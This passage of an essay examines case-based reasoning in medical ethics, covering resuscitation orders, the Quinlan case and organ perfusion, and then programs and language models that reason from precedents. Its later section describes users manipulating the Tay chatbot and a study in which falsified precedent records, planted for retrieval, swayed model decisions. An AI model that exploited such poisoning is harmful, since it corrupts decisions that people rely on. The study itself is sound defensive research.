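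A more recent English case concerned Janet Tracey, who had lung cancer and had broken her neck in a car crash. In 2011 doctors in Cambridge placed a do-not-resuscitate (DNACPR) notice in her file without consulting her. Her family went to court, and in 2014 the Court of Appeal held that doctors must normally involve a patient in such a decision. By 2020 her case was close to a paradigm. Anyone who compared it with a DNACPR decision made without consulting a care-home resident could see what was wrong with that decision, even if the practice had become normal in the home.

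Casuists can add that principles are no safer from bias. Someone who thinks that a disabled woman has little to gain from living longer will apply the principle of beneficence with the same prejudice.

This reply shows that casuistry isn't bound to repeat its culture's mistakes, but it doesn't fully answer Kopelman, because people have to see consultation as relevant before they will think of Tracey's case. In 2020 many of the people making the decisions apparently didn't think of the case, although the ruling was six years old. It took complaints from families and an outside regulator to make the comparison, so the correction depended on people with other views who could look at the cases and object.

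A predictor trained on past orders is more easily misled than a casuist by the 508 undiscussed decisions, because it gives each of them the same weight as Tracey's case. A casuist would let Tracey's case outweigh them all because of the reason the court gave. Hospitals could partly fix this by recording who discussed each decision with whom, so that developers could leave undiscussed decisions out of the training data. That would have removed 508 of the 9,679 decisions, but some of the remaining 9,171 probably followed a hurried telephone call to a frightened person who agreed with whatever the doctor suggested. It would be safer to store the patient's own words separately from the order and train the predictor on those.

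## Two medical practices that arrived without precedent

The doctors who wrote orders in 2020 without discussing them could have looked to Janet Tracey's case, but some decisions have no such precedent. By the 1970s ventilators could keep alive people who would never regain consciousness, and nobody had settled whether doctors could switch one off. More recently, a technique for recovering donated organs has raised a question that transplant surgeons had never faced. In both disputes, people who argued from earlier cases found more than one that seemed to fit.

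### Karen Quinlan's ventilator

On the night of 15 April 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey, stopped breathing for at least two periods of fifteen minutes. Nobody established why. Her friends tried mouth-to-mouth, an ambulance took her to hospital, and doctors put her on a ventilator. Chief Justice Hughes (1976) wrote in *In re Quinlan* that she had cycles of sleep and waking. When awake she blinked, grimaced and cried out, but the doctors believed that she was aware of nothing, and they called her condition a persistent vegetative state. She lost at least forty pounds, a tube fed her, and a team of four nurses cared for her around the clock. No doctor would predict that she could live more than a year.

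Karen Ann Quinlan's father, Joseph, asked a court to make him her guardian, with the power to stop her ventilator. Her doctors, the hospital, the county prosecutor, the state and a court-appointed guardian all opposed him. At first he argued that she was already dead, which would have put her at the start of Jonsen's series on life support, where nobody has a duty to treat. But she met none of the criteria for brain death that a Harvard committee had proposed in 1968, and during the trial the parties agreed that she was alive. The trial judge refused her father's request because medical standards of the time didn't permit stopping the ventilator.

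### Killing, refusing treatment and stopping futile care

The prosecutor and the state's attorney general compared switching off the ventilator with killing, because it would hasten her death and New Jersey law punished the unlawful killing of another person as homicide. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, switching it off could also be seen as a breach of doctors' duty to preserve life, or of a guardian's duty to act in his ward's best interests.

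Her father's case depended on a comparison with refusing treatment, and the closest New Jersey precedent seemed to go against him. In 1971 the state's Supreme Court had approved a blood transfusion for Delores Heston, a badly injured young woman whose religion forbade it.

The doctors' testimony suggested a comparison with futile care. Sidney Diamond, a neurologist called by the state, thought no doctor would give a patient like Karen large amounts of blood after a sudden haemorrhage, or perform major surgery on her. But he also thought none would switch off her ventilator unless she was brain-dead. Julius Korein, a neurologist called by her father, described an unwritten practice for patients dying in agony from cancer. If such a patient stopped breathing, the doctors he knew would not resuscitate them or put them on a ventilator.

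| | Delores Heston | Karen Quinlan | The dying cancer patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the patient recover? | yes | no | no |
| Would treatment be a heavy, lasting burden? | no | yes | yes |
| Could the patient state a choice? | no | no | yes |
| Was the patient in great pain? | not mentioned | unknown | yes |
| Accepted decision | treat | | don't treat |

If a program records a "no" for every question the opinion leaves unanswered, Karen differs from Heston on two questions and from the cancer patient on the other two, so counting differences gives a tie.

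Hughes decided between the cases by explaining which differences mattered. In his view, the state's interest in preserving life weakens, and the patient's right to decide grows, as the treatment becomes more invasive and the outlook gets worse. Heston had needed surgery and blood, and could then expect a long and healthy life. Karen needed a ventilator, a feeding tube, a catheter, antibiotics and constant nursing, and would never regain awareness. Hughes then imagined her waking briefly, fully lucid, and learning that she would soon return to the same state. He had no doubt that she could refuse the ventilator, and he saw no logical difference between her refusal and the cancer patient's.

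Karen Quinlan wasn't going to wake, so somebody had to choose for her. Friends testified that she had spoken firmly against artificially prolonging the lives of dying patients, but the court gave these remarks little weight because it found them too remote and impersonal. It let her guardian and family judge what she would have chosen. Chief Justice Hughes argued that society should accept their decision because the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same for themselves. The court therefore relied on a guess about what most people would want rather than on her own statements. Critics of preference predictors would object to that, and the court had no survey to support its guess.

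Hughes gave two reasons why stopping treatment would not be criminal homicide. Karen would die of natural causes that already existed, and even if her death counted as homicide, it wouldn't be unlawful, because stopping treatment was an exercise of her constitutional right to privacy. The first reason isn't enough by itself. If an heir had switched off the ventilator to inherit sooner, Karen would have died of the same causes, and everyone would have called it murder. Her father differs from the heir because he had the authority to exercise her right, so the comparison with refusing treatment was also needed to show why the case differed from killing.

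The argument has a gap, though. Hughes wrote that the cancer patient would "a fortiori" not be kept on a ventilator against his will, but Korein's example was about never starting one. Diamond thought that stopping was a different matter. For anyone who agrees with him, the fact that the ventilator is being stopped is an additional reason against the decision, so Korein's precedent doesn't bind under the strict a fortiori rule that Horty formalised. Hughes could treat it as binding only because he had already decided that the difference between not starting and stopping didn't count.

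### How an exception became a paradigm

The court made Joseph Quinlan her guardian and let him choose her doctors. If the doctors and the family agreed that she had no reasonable chance of regaining awareness and that the ventilator should stop, they had to consult a hospital ethics committee. If the committee agreed that she had no such chance, the ventilator could be withdrawn without civil or criminal liability.

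Hughes had taken the idea of a committee from Karen Teel, a paediatrician, who wanted doctors, social workers, lawyers and theologians to explore a patient's options together. The court asked its committee only about prognosis, which neurologists were better qualified to judge than theologians.

Doctors weaned Karen off the ventilator in May 1976, and to the experts' surprise she kept breathing. She lived until 1985 with a feeding tube, which her father never asked anyone to remove. The ruling depended on her right to refuse treatment, not on how soon she would die, so her survival doesn't undermine it. But her survival did raise a new marginal case, which was whether a feeding tube was like a ventilator. The same court decided in *In re Conroy* (1985) that it was, and admitted that it had been wrong to disregard what Karen had told her friends.

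By then her case had become a starting point for others. According to *Quinlan, in Re*, an encyclopaedia entry, nearly every state appellate court that considered the issue followed the decision. Jonsen allowed for this when he wrote that unprecedented circumstances can turn a marginal case into a paradigm. Still, a program that stored the case in March 1976 would have recorded that she would die soon without the ventilator and that her earlier remarks carried little weight. Someone would have had to correct the first entry within weeks and the second nine years later.

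### Restarting circulation in a dead donor

Organ donation after circulatory death is an established practice. A family agrees to withdraw life support from a patient with no hope of meaningful recovery, and the patient's heart stops. Doctors declare death and wait to make sure the heart doesn't restart by itself. Surgeons then remove the organs. According to *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP)*, a page from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees American transplantation, there were about 8,000 such donors in 2025. They made up 49.2% of deceased donors, up from 36.1% in 2023.

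Organs begin to deteriorate as soon as blood stops flowing, and normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) limits the damage. After the declaration of death, surgeons block the vessels that lead to the brain, connect a pump, and send warm, oxygen-rich blood through part of the body. In the abdominal version, they block the aorta above the abdominal organs, and the heart stays still. In the thoracoabdominal version, the blood also reaches the chest, and the heart may beat again inside the donor.

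Supporters compare NRP with the established practice, arguing that the donor has died and the surgeons are only preserving organs they could have removed anyway. AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), a statement from the American organ procurement organisations, stresses that the patient's own medical team determines death, independently of the donation.

Critics compare normothermic regional perfusion with resuscitating a patient who was not to be resuscitated. Doctors let the patient's heart stop on the understanding that nobody will restart it, and minutes later another team restores his circulation with a pump. In June 2021 the American College of Physicians (2021) recommended pausing the practice. Its main argument, quoted in Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024), is that doctors declared the patient dead because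 his circulation had stopped irreversibly, but once the pump restores it, that judgement "was apparently inaccurate". The college accepted that the donor's brain then meets the criteria for brain death, but only because of what the surgeons did. It therefore described the procedure as organ retrieval after cardiac arrest and "the induction of brain death".

Parent, Caplan and colleagues (2022), in *Response to American College of Physician's statement on the ethics of transplant*, answered that NRP respects both the legal definition of death and the dead donor rule, which allows surgeons to take vital organs only from people who have died. Three people on the college's side defended its statement in the same journal that year, according to Relias Media's *Ethical Controversy Persists Over Organ Procurement Method*. The lawyers Alexandra Glazier and Alexander Capron also wrote in 2022 that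 NRP and American legal standards for death "are not aligned". OPTN (2023), the national transplant network, cites their article in its ethics paper.

Much of this dispute is about the word "irreversible". If it meant that nobody could restart the circulation, the established practice would be hard to justify too, because doctors can sometimes restart a heart that has been still for several minutes. Surgeons even transplant hearts from these donors, and the hearts beat again in the recipients. Hospitals therefore use a weaker condition, that the loss of circulation is permanent, meaning that it won't return by itself and nobody will restore it. The American Society of Transplantation's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP)* also uses the word "permanent". But NRP restores circulation, and the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross argues in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead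 donor rule'* (2026) that surgeons are therefore taking organs from people who are no longer dead. The reason for accepting the established practice, that nobody will restore the donor's circulation, seems to count against NRP.

A supporter can reply that the loss of circulation always mattered because the brain dies without it, and that blood never returns to the donor's brain. The college's objection about inducing brain death is to this reply. The supporter can answer that in ordinary donation the brain may also finish dying after death is declared, because nobody sends blood to it, and nobody calls that inducing brain death. That seems a fair answer, but in ordinary donation no blood is moving that could reach the brain, whereas in NRP the surgeons create a circulation and then have to keep it out of the head.

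A man who refused resuscitation probably didn't want doctors to bring him back to a life he found unbearable, and a pump that bypasses his brain won't do that. OPTN's *Response to Questions from the Community* states that families must be able to learn why surgeons use NRP, that organs may start functioning again, and how surgeons keep blood from the brain. If a family agrees after that explanation, the comparison with unwanted resuscitation is much weaker, though their consent doesn't show that the donor is dead.

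### When the clamps failed

Until recently these arguments were based on the assumption that surgeons could keep blood out of the brain. In September 2024 HRSA received a letter alleging risks to patients, and a year later HRSA (2025) directed the transplant network to set up a working group on NRP. That November the network confirmed that blood had reached the brain in some procedures. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) lists unnoticed connecting vessels, unusual anatomy and failed clamps as possible causes, and calls the events extremely rare. Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to HRSA, told NPR there had been signs of life.

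In May 2026, the network's president issued stricter recommendations in *A Message to the OPTN Community* (Magee, 2026). OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* gives them in full. Surgeons should cut the vessels to the brain as well as block them, and let them drain, so that no pressure can push blood into the head. They must not use paralysing drugs, which could hide a movement or an attempt to breathe. If a sign of life appears, the donor must return at once to the care of the team that had been treating him.

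The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with the claim that NRP simply preserves the organs of a dead person, since it implies that a movement by the donor could overturn the declaration of death. But it fits kinetics, because a new circumstance moves the case from one paradigm to another, and the donor becomes a patient again.

The network's board approved the first national policy on NRP on 6 November 2026, to take effect a month later. NPR reports that the policy requires surgeons to cut the vessels as well as clamp them. Morgan doubts this adds much protection, since most surgeons already do both. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, considers NRP ethical and safe if surgeons do it properly. Matthew DeCamp, a bioethicist in Colorado, thinks the network should have resolved the fundamental questions first. The American College of Physicians still has objections, especially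 to the thoracoabdominal version, which it listed among current controversies in a statement to a Senate committee (American College of Physicians, 2025).

Cutting the vessels reduces the risk that a donor will feel something, but it does not answer the college's original objection. It may strengthen that objection, since the surgeons now do more to make sure that the brain dies.

### Do rival paradigms need a theory?

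Tom Tomlinson, in *Casuistry in Medical Ethics* (1994), and Kevin Wildes, in *The Priesthood of Bioethics and the Return of Casuistry* (1993), doubted that reasoning from cases could do what its supporters hoped. Their criticisms suggest the following argument about rival paradigms:

1. A new case resembles one paradigm in some respects and a rival paradigm in others.
2. A resemblance counts only if some maxim makes it relevant. Having no circulation matters in NRP because of a maxim about taking organs only from the dead.
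3. To choose between the paradigms, the casuist must decide which maxim matters more in the new case.
4. The paradigms can't decide this, because each is a case in which its own maxim clearly prevails.
5. So the casuist needs something else, such as a moral theory that ranks the maxims.

Wildes, a Jesuit philosopher, added that the early casuists shared a faith and that their Church had the authority to settle disputes. A modern hospital has neither, so its casuists may disagree about the paradigm cases themselves.

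Jonsen's answer is kinetics, in which a paradigm's influence on a new case depends on the circumstances. The casuist can notice that "preserve life" weakens as the prognosis gets worse and judge where this patient stands, without ranking it above or below "respect a refusal" for all cases. This challenges step 4, because a series of cases between two paradigms can show where one maxim starts to outweigh the other, though neither paradigm shows this alone.

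Carson Strong, whose procedure inspired Truth-Teller, replied to the critics in *Critiques of Casuistry and Why They Are Mistaken* (1999). His procedure looks for a paradigm for each option, so finding rival paradigms is part of the method, not a sign of failure. Listing the possible differences in advance also makes it harder to choose a convenient paradigm and ignore the other. Strong doesn't claim that this will settle every case, but he thinks other methods usually do no better where it doesn't.

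*Quinlan* mostly supports Jonsen and Strong. Hughes had one paradigm for treating and another for not treating, named two circumstances that separated them, and judged which paradigm Karen's case was closer to. He relied on a constitutional right, but not on a theory that ranked it against the value of life in every case. The people who accepted the result did so for different reasons, and they would have taken much longer to agree on a theory. The Catholic bishop whose statement went before the court permitted withdrawal because the ventilator was an "extraordinary" means of preserving life, which nobody had a duty to use. Korein thought putting a dying man on a ventilator was a misuse of technology.

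The critics are right about one step, though, because the court's comparison with the cancer patient depended on treating stopping treatment as no different from not starting it, and no case it cited established that. Wildes could also point out that Joseph Quinlan made his own decision as the early casuists recommended, by asking his priest. The court refused to treat the Church's teaching as a legal precedent and considered it only as evidence of his character.

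NRP supports the critics more. A casuist can arrange a series of cases from ordinary donation after circulatory death, through abdominal NRP and thoracoabdominal NRP, to a donor who moves when blood reaches his brain. Nearly everyone accepts the first and would stop at the last. The casuist can even use kinetics to identify the circumstance that matters to most people, whether blood reaches the brain. But he can't use it to show Ross that this is the right circumstance, because she thinks restoring circulation to the body is enough to undo the declaration of death. They disagree about what death is, and adding more cases to the series won't resolve that.

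A theory of death would resolve the dispute over NRP for people who accepted the theory, but Ross and Lynch would probably choose different theories, for much the same reasons that they now choose different paradigms. So the critics are right that the cases don't settle the dispute, but a theory wouldn't settle it either. The national policy was based on the one point both sides accept, that nobody should restore blood flow to the donor's brain. This made the practice safer, though DeCamp may be right that this isn't enough to justify the practice.

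### A program that can decline to answer

A casuist faced with normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) can say that she doesn't know, but a program that copies the nearest precedent always gives an answer, because some precedent is always nearest, however much it differs from the new case. The usual remedy is a distance threshold, which makes the program abstain if the nearest precedent differs from the new case by more than a set amount.

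Suppose a hospital tests such a program on 100 past patients and asks an ethics committee to grade its answers. The numbers below are invented.

| Differences from nearest precedent | Patients | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 |
| 1 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 3 or more | 10 | 5 |

Without a threshold, the program answers all 100 cases and gets 15 wrong. The hospital can reduce the errors by letting it answer fewer.

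| Largest difference allowed | Cases answered | Errors | Error rate among answers | Cases left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 60 |
| 1 | 70 | 4 | 5.7% | 30 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 11.1% | 10 |
| no limit | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0 |

Lowering the limit from two differences to one refers 20 more patients to people. The program would have been wrong about six of them. If people never made mistakes, the referrals would prevent six errors, so the stricter limit is worth having if a referral does less than 0.3 times as much harm as an error. If people would get four of the 20 wrong, the referrals would prevent a net two errors, and each would have to do less than 0.1 times as much harm as an error. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the general principle in 1970: a program should decline to answer when the expected harm from a mistake is greater than the harm from declining. In a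 hospital, assessing both harms is partly a moral judgement, so setting the threshold is too.

No threshold removes the last error, which the program made about a patient who matched a precedent exactly.

### What the checks miss

The program should also abstain when its closest precedents conflict. The case of the woman who choked on her lunch was two steps from the nearest precedent for each decision, so a distance threshold of two would still let the program answer. It therefore needs a separate conflict check that compares these two distances and makes it abstain if they are too similar.

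The table applies both checks to patients from the small case base on DNR orders. The program may answer only if the nearest precedent is at most two steps away and the nearest precedent for the opposite decision is at least two steps farther away than that.

| Patient | Code | Nearest "withhold" | Nearest "attempt" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying of the expected illness, daughter confirms the order | 11100 | 1 | 3 | withhold |
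| Chokes, daughter confirms the order | 10110 | 3 | 3 | abstain (too far, and a conflict) |
| Chokes, no relative present | 10010 | 2 | 2 | abstain (conflict) |
| Breathing tube blocked | 11010 | 1 | 3 | withhold |
| Miami man, before anyone found his order | 00000 | 2 | 0 | attempt |

The checks work for the first three patients but miss two bad answers. The man with the blocked tube passes both checks because his reversible cause counts as only one difference, so the program would still need the a fortiori rule to catch his case. The Miami man passes all three tests because the code doesn't include his tattoo.

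The first NRP donor would have got through in the same way. A transplant program might have stored only ordinary donations after circulatory death, recording whether doctors had withdrawn life support, whether the family had agreed, whether the waiting period had passed, and whether an independent doctor had declared death. The new donor would match on every point. The program wouldn't have recorded whether anyone restarted the circulation, because until then nobody had. The conflict check would find nothing, because every stored case would have the same outcome, and cases about unwanted resuscitation would be in another department's records. A gap like this can last for years. In September 2025 HRSA was still telling the network to collect data on how surgeons blocked blood flow to the brain and whether they had inserted the tubes before or after death.

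A person has to notice the missing feature, as Morgan did when she reported what she knew of these procedures. A hospital can make this more likely by letting any staff member send a case for review, even when the program's confidence is high.

### After the program abstains

When a program abstains, somebody still has to decide what to do in the time the patient's condition allows. The program might prompt the staff for more facts. Suppose they don't yet know whether the woman who choked had revoked her order, or what her family thinks. The program can try each possible answer and check whether the result changes. If she had revoked the order, her code would be one step from the precedent in which a patient changed his mind, and the program would recommend CPR. The family's view doesn't change the result, so the program should prompt the staff about revocation first. The family may still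 know something useful that the five questions leave out.

A program can also follow a default. In a cardiac arrest the default is usually CPR, because there is little time to decide. Hughes quotes the Harvard committee's remark that once breathing and heartbeat stopped, the brain "would die in a few minutes". A program that replies "consult the ethics committee" without telling the staff what to do while they wait has in effect advised them to let the patient die.

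Even a short search for a do-not-resuscitate order can reduce a patient's chance of survival. Suppose that immediate CPR gives a man a 20% chance of survival, that each minute of delay lowers that chance by two percentage points, and that a nurse needs two minutes to check his file. If she checks first, his chance falls to 16%. If she starts CPR while a colleague checks, and he had refused it, he gets two minutes of unwanted compressions. Suppose also that those two minutes do a quarter of the harm of a full unwanted resuscitation, and that the death of a man who wanted to live is ten times as bad as a full unwanted resuscitation. On these invented numbers, she should start at once unless the probability that he refused is above about 62%. If she already has good evidence of a refusal, she should check first.

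For slower decisions the program can refer the case to a clinician or an ethics committee, as the New Jersey court did with Karen Quinlan. She had been on the ventilator for almost a year when the court ruled, so waiting for a committee to meet did her little harm. Hughes rejected asking a judge to confirm every such decision because it would be "impossibly cumbersome", and a hospital that sets its threshold for referral too low will have the same problem with its committee. The program should also give its reason for abstaining, so that reviewers know whether to look at the patient afresh because there is no close precedent or to compare two close precedents that conflict.

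Some referrals can happen before an emergency. When a doctor writes a DNR order, the program can vary the factors coded for the patient one at a time and list the changes that would make it abstain. For a patient with heart failure, a sudden reversible cause, such as choking, would be one of those changes under the a fortiori rule. The doctor can then ask her what she would want if she choked, while she can still answer.

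## Language models that are given cases to reason from

The earlier programs could compare patients only on features that somebody had coded, so the five-question code left out the Miami man's tattoo. A language model can work directly from the doctors' notes, including the underlined "NOT" and the signature, without the hand-coding that SIROCCO needed.

The drawback is that nobody can see the measure of similarity any more. One common way to find similar cases is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The program then compares two lists, a and b, for instance with the formula

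similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The woman with a DNR order who choked on her lunch is (3, 4), the heart-failure patient with a DNR order is (0, 5), and a complaint about hospital lunches is (5, 0). The choking woman's similarity score is 0.8 with the heart-failure patient and 0.6 with the complaint. Here the first number evidently represents food and the second resuscitation. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, so a doctor who thinks the cause of an arrest should count double would not know which number, if any, to double.

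A language model can also compare cases without such a score. Someone puts the old cases and the new one into the prompt (the text the model receives) and asks for a decision. The model compares them internally, so the doctor sees only the decision and any explanation the model gives. If the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the way it compares cases may change without anyone at the hospital choosing to change it.

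### The majority view on the web

Language models learn partly from the web, so they have absorbed many people's moral verdicts before anyone gives them a case. An older idea was to have a program search the web for descriptions of an act and adopt the reaction that most people expressed. This looks a little like casuistry, which also starts from widely accepted verdicts.

The usual cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and that learned partly from what users wrote to it. Within a day, users had got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Tay had picked up the views of the users who tried hardest to teach it, who were far from a majority.

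A genuine majority can also mislead a program. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar published at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, points out that pooled judgments can be inconsistent. Suppose three doctors consider the woman who choked and agree that staff should withhold CPR only if her order is valid and covers choking.

| | Is the order valid? | Does it cover choking? | Withhold CPR? |
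|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| Second doctor | yes | no | no |
| Third doctor | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each doctor's answers are consistent, but a program that took the majority answer to each question would return the answers that the order is valid, that it covers choking, and that staff should attempt CPR anyway.

### Building a case repository

Researchers at the University of Washington proposed choosing both the cases and the judges. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe how to assemble cases that could guide an AI system's answers in a sensitive field. They began with legal advice:

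1. *Collect seed cases.* The team gathered 33 questions that people might put to an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum on legal problems. In one, the owner of a mobile-game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to adopt.
2. *Ask experts which features matter.* In August 2023, 20 legal experts discussed the seed cases in six online workshops. For the game company they named five dimensions: where it operates, whether children play, what data it collects, whether its advertisers collect data too, and how its terms of service are worded.
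3. *Generate variations.* GPT-4 rewrote a seed case along one dimension at a time. In its three versions of the advertising question, the advertisers collect nothing, collect data for themselves, or collect data and share it with the company.
4. *Collect judgments.* Members of the public see a case with five possible replies: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer, and a follow-up question. They rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate each reply is and how likely it is to harm them or others. They can also repair a generated case that makes no sense.

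This is close to Jonsen's method. The experts do the morphology by naming the dimensions. The variations form a series, as in his taxonomy, and a change in the raters' answers along that series would correspond to his kinetics. For the woman who choked, doctors might name what stopped her heart, whether she had foreseen it, and whose judgment the order recorded. A model could then write versions in which she and her doctor had discussed choking, only heart failure, or nothing.

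Even when a language model writes the new cases, the method can require many ratings. Three versions of each of the 33 seed cases along each of five dimensions would make 495 new cases. If ten raters per case each answered three questions about each of five replies, they would give 74,250 ratings.

The raters judge which reply an AI system should give, not the moral question itself. A repository could therefore show that people want a chatbot to refuse to advise a nurse about CPR without containing anyone's view on whether she should start it. Hospitals would have to change the fourth step to get precedents in the casuist's sense.

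Feng and colleagues reported no results from the ratings and were then only beginning to approach medical experts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with the team, supports the approach and traces it to the common law and to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's defence of reasoning by analogy. The approach is attractive because people can often agree about a case when they can't agree on a principle, as Karen Quinlan's bishop and her father's neurologist did about her ventilator.

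### Deciding from a group's own precedents

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023), two members of the same team, tested whether precedents lead to better decisions than rules do. In one task, participants decided whether a Reddit community would keep or remove a comment. In the other, they rated how toxic a post would seem to people with a particular experience of online abuse.

For each new item, a program used embeddings to retrieve the 15 most similar past items. A person or a language model then marked each one as a precedent, or as inapplicable because an important circumstance was different. The decisions in the precedents determined the answer. Other participants, and the model in a separate run, worked from the written guidelines instead. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the precedents led to the group's actual decision than the guidelines did.

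| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen online abuse but not been a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Had seen it and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Coronavirus forum | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Games forum | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Forum where people ask whether they behaved badly | +3.3 | +10.6 |

The gains in the last row could be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum tolerates so much that a clearer standard made little difference.

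They also asked the people for a free final answer after they had read the precedents. In the first four groups, these free answers were no better than answers based on the guidelines. So the precedents helped only when people had to follow the ones they had selected. (In the fifth group the pattern was reversed, and the free answers beat the guidelines by 20 points.)

Whether that is a reason to make precedents binding on doctors too depends on what counted as correct. The right answers came from the same records as the precedents, so anyone who overrode a bad precedent for a good reason would have been marked wrong. That scoring is fair for moderators, whose job is to apply their community's standards, but in a hospital it would reward a program for copying the DNACPR decisions of 2020 that nobody had discussed with the patients.

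### How recorded decisions affect the next one

In a newer study, *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how retrieved precedents affect a model's verdict. They gave models requests for refunds and similar claims, together with a written policy and three past cases. In one request, a customer wants a refund for a computer game because an update removed the cooperative mode. He bought it nine days ago and has played for three hours. The policy guarantees a refund only to people who have played for less than two hours, and leaves other requests to discretion.

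The three past cases were near-copies of the customer's new request, altered to make the claim plainly weaker. In one, the customer had played for 120 hours. When the records showed that the company had denied these claims, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash denied the new request in all six attempts. After the researchers changed only the three recorded decisions to "approve", the model approved the request all six times.

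This change raised DeepSeek's approval rate by an average of 42 percentage points on 65 requests that were close calls for that model. The effect was 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and, on a different set of policies, 31 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. In a separate comparison, letting DeepSeek reason at length before answering reduced the effect from 55 points to 38.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. The table shows DeepSeek's approval rates with past cases, compared with 55.1% without them.

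| Recorded decisions | Past cases with strong claims | Past cases with weak claims |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Two of these results are roughly what the a fortiori rule requires. A company that has approved weaker claims than this one ought to approve it too, and the rate rose to 73.6% in that situation. If the company has denied stronger claims, it ought to deny this one, and the rate fell to 5.6%. The answers were consistent with the records in both situations, even though the records were wrong.

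The results for correct records are harder to defend. Approving a stronger claim or denying a weaker one does not determine how the current claim should be decided, yet both kinds of precedent pushed approval below 55.1%. Even when no decisions were shown, approval was 26 points lower with strong past cases than with weak ones, perhaps because a middling request looks poor beside a strong one.

That could have been a useful correction if the borderline requests really lacked something important. To check, three people judged 40 of the requests using only the policy. The facts of the past cases had about the same effect on requests these people would approve (25 points) as on those they would deny (23 points), so the effect wasn't simply a correction. In a hospital, a patient with a modest chance of surviving CPR might look hopeless if the program happened to retrieve the cases of three patients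 with excellent chances.

Hospitals would rarely have a past case nearly identical to the new one. When Yao and colleagues used past cases modelled on a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions dropped from 43 points to 9, and the smaller effect might be due to chance. The facts still shifted approval by 22 points. These cases were refund claims, and nobody has shown that the results apply to resuscitation decisions.

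The team also tried to protect the model from wrong records by having a second model decide each stored case again before it was used. Without this check, decisions shifted by 40 points when the team falsified a quarter of the records and placed those where the search would find them. Checking reduced the shift to between 5 and 10 points. But the improvement fell short of the team's target on the measure it had chosen in advance, which also counted the checker's own mistakes. Checking moral precedents this way has a deeper problem. Janet Tracey's case carries weight because a court decided it after hearing both sides, and a model that decides it again replaces the court's authority with its own output.

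### Language models on clinical dilemmas

Two studies from 2026 put medical dilemmas to language models but gave them no precedents. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 cases from fields including critical care, palliative care and psychiatry. A language model drafted 110 candidate cases, and physicians rejected 60 of them. Each case ends with two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 physicians, all based in the United States, answered once.

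The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation got more than 70% of their votes. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about 82% of cases. The average correlation between how much a model's answers varied and how much the physicians disagreed was close to zero. A hospital therefore couldn't make a program abstain on contested cases by asking the same model several times and checking whether its answers changed.

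The researchers next reworded the sentences that expressed the conflict of values. On three models, even a complete rewording changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when they repeated the original text. This is reassuring because a decision about a patient shouldn't depend on a nurse's choice of words. But reversing the meaning of the same sentences changed only 23% of decisions. Some of the cases where the decision stayed the same may have had other sufficient reasons for it, which a casuist would want to identify.

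To infer each model's priorities, the team coded whether a recommendation promotes (+1), violates (−1) or doesn't affect (0) each of the four principles. They then fitted weights to the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J.

Here p is the proportion of answers that favour the first recommendation, each Δ is the first recommendation's score minus the second's, and the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Autonomy's share of the total weight was 43.7% for the physicians and between 6% and 13% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro. The other eight models were no further from the physicians' overall profile than most individual physicians were.

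Such a low weight on autonomy would be alarming in a program advising on refusals of CPR. But the formula is a weighted sum, and no weighted sum could fit even MedEthEx's four training cases. The shares also depend on who codes the recommendations. When other physicians recoded them, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the twelve models. The overall comparison was more stable, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity Sonar Pro remained furthest from the physicians.

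Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models 60 yes/no questions, a third of them about clinical practice. Each model answered each question three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small, older Llama-3-8B never changed an answer, though Claude declined to answer one question all three times. GPT-5 was consistent on 95% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90% and DeepSeek-R1 on 85%.

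Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.55, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. All five models agreed on 32 of the 59 cases that every model answered. Only Llama differed in another 13, so the four larger models agreed on 45, or 76%. A hospital's choice of model would therefore affect the advice it received in a substantial minority of cases.

Mitsuyama and colleagues did not define correct answers and had no trained ethicist on their panel, so the study can't show whether any of the advice was good. Neither set of cases concentrates on resuscitation, and consistent answers about a psychiatric hold are weak evidence that answers about a patient who has choked would also be consistent.

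### Vignettes that have done the first step

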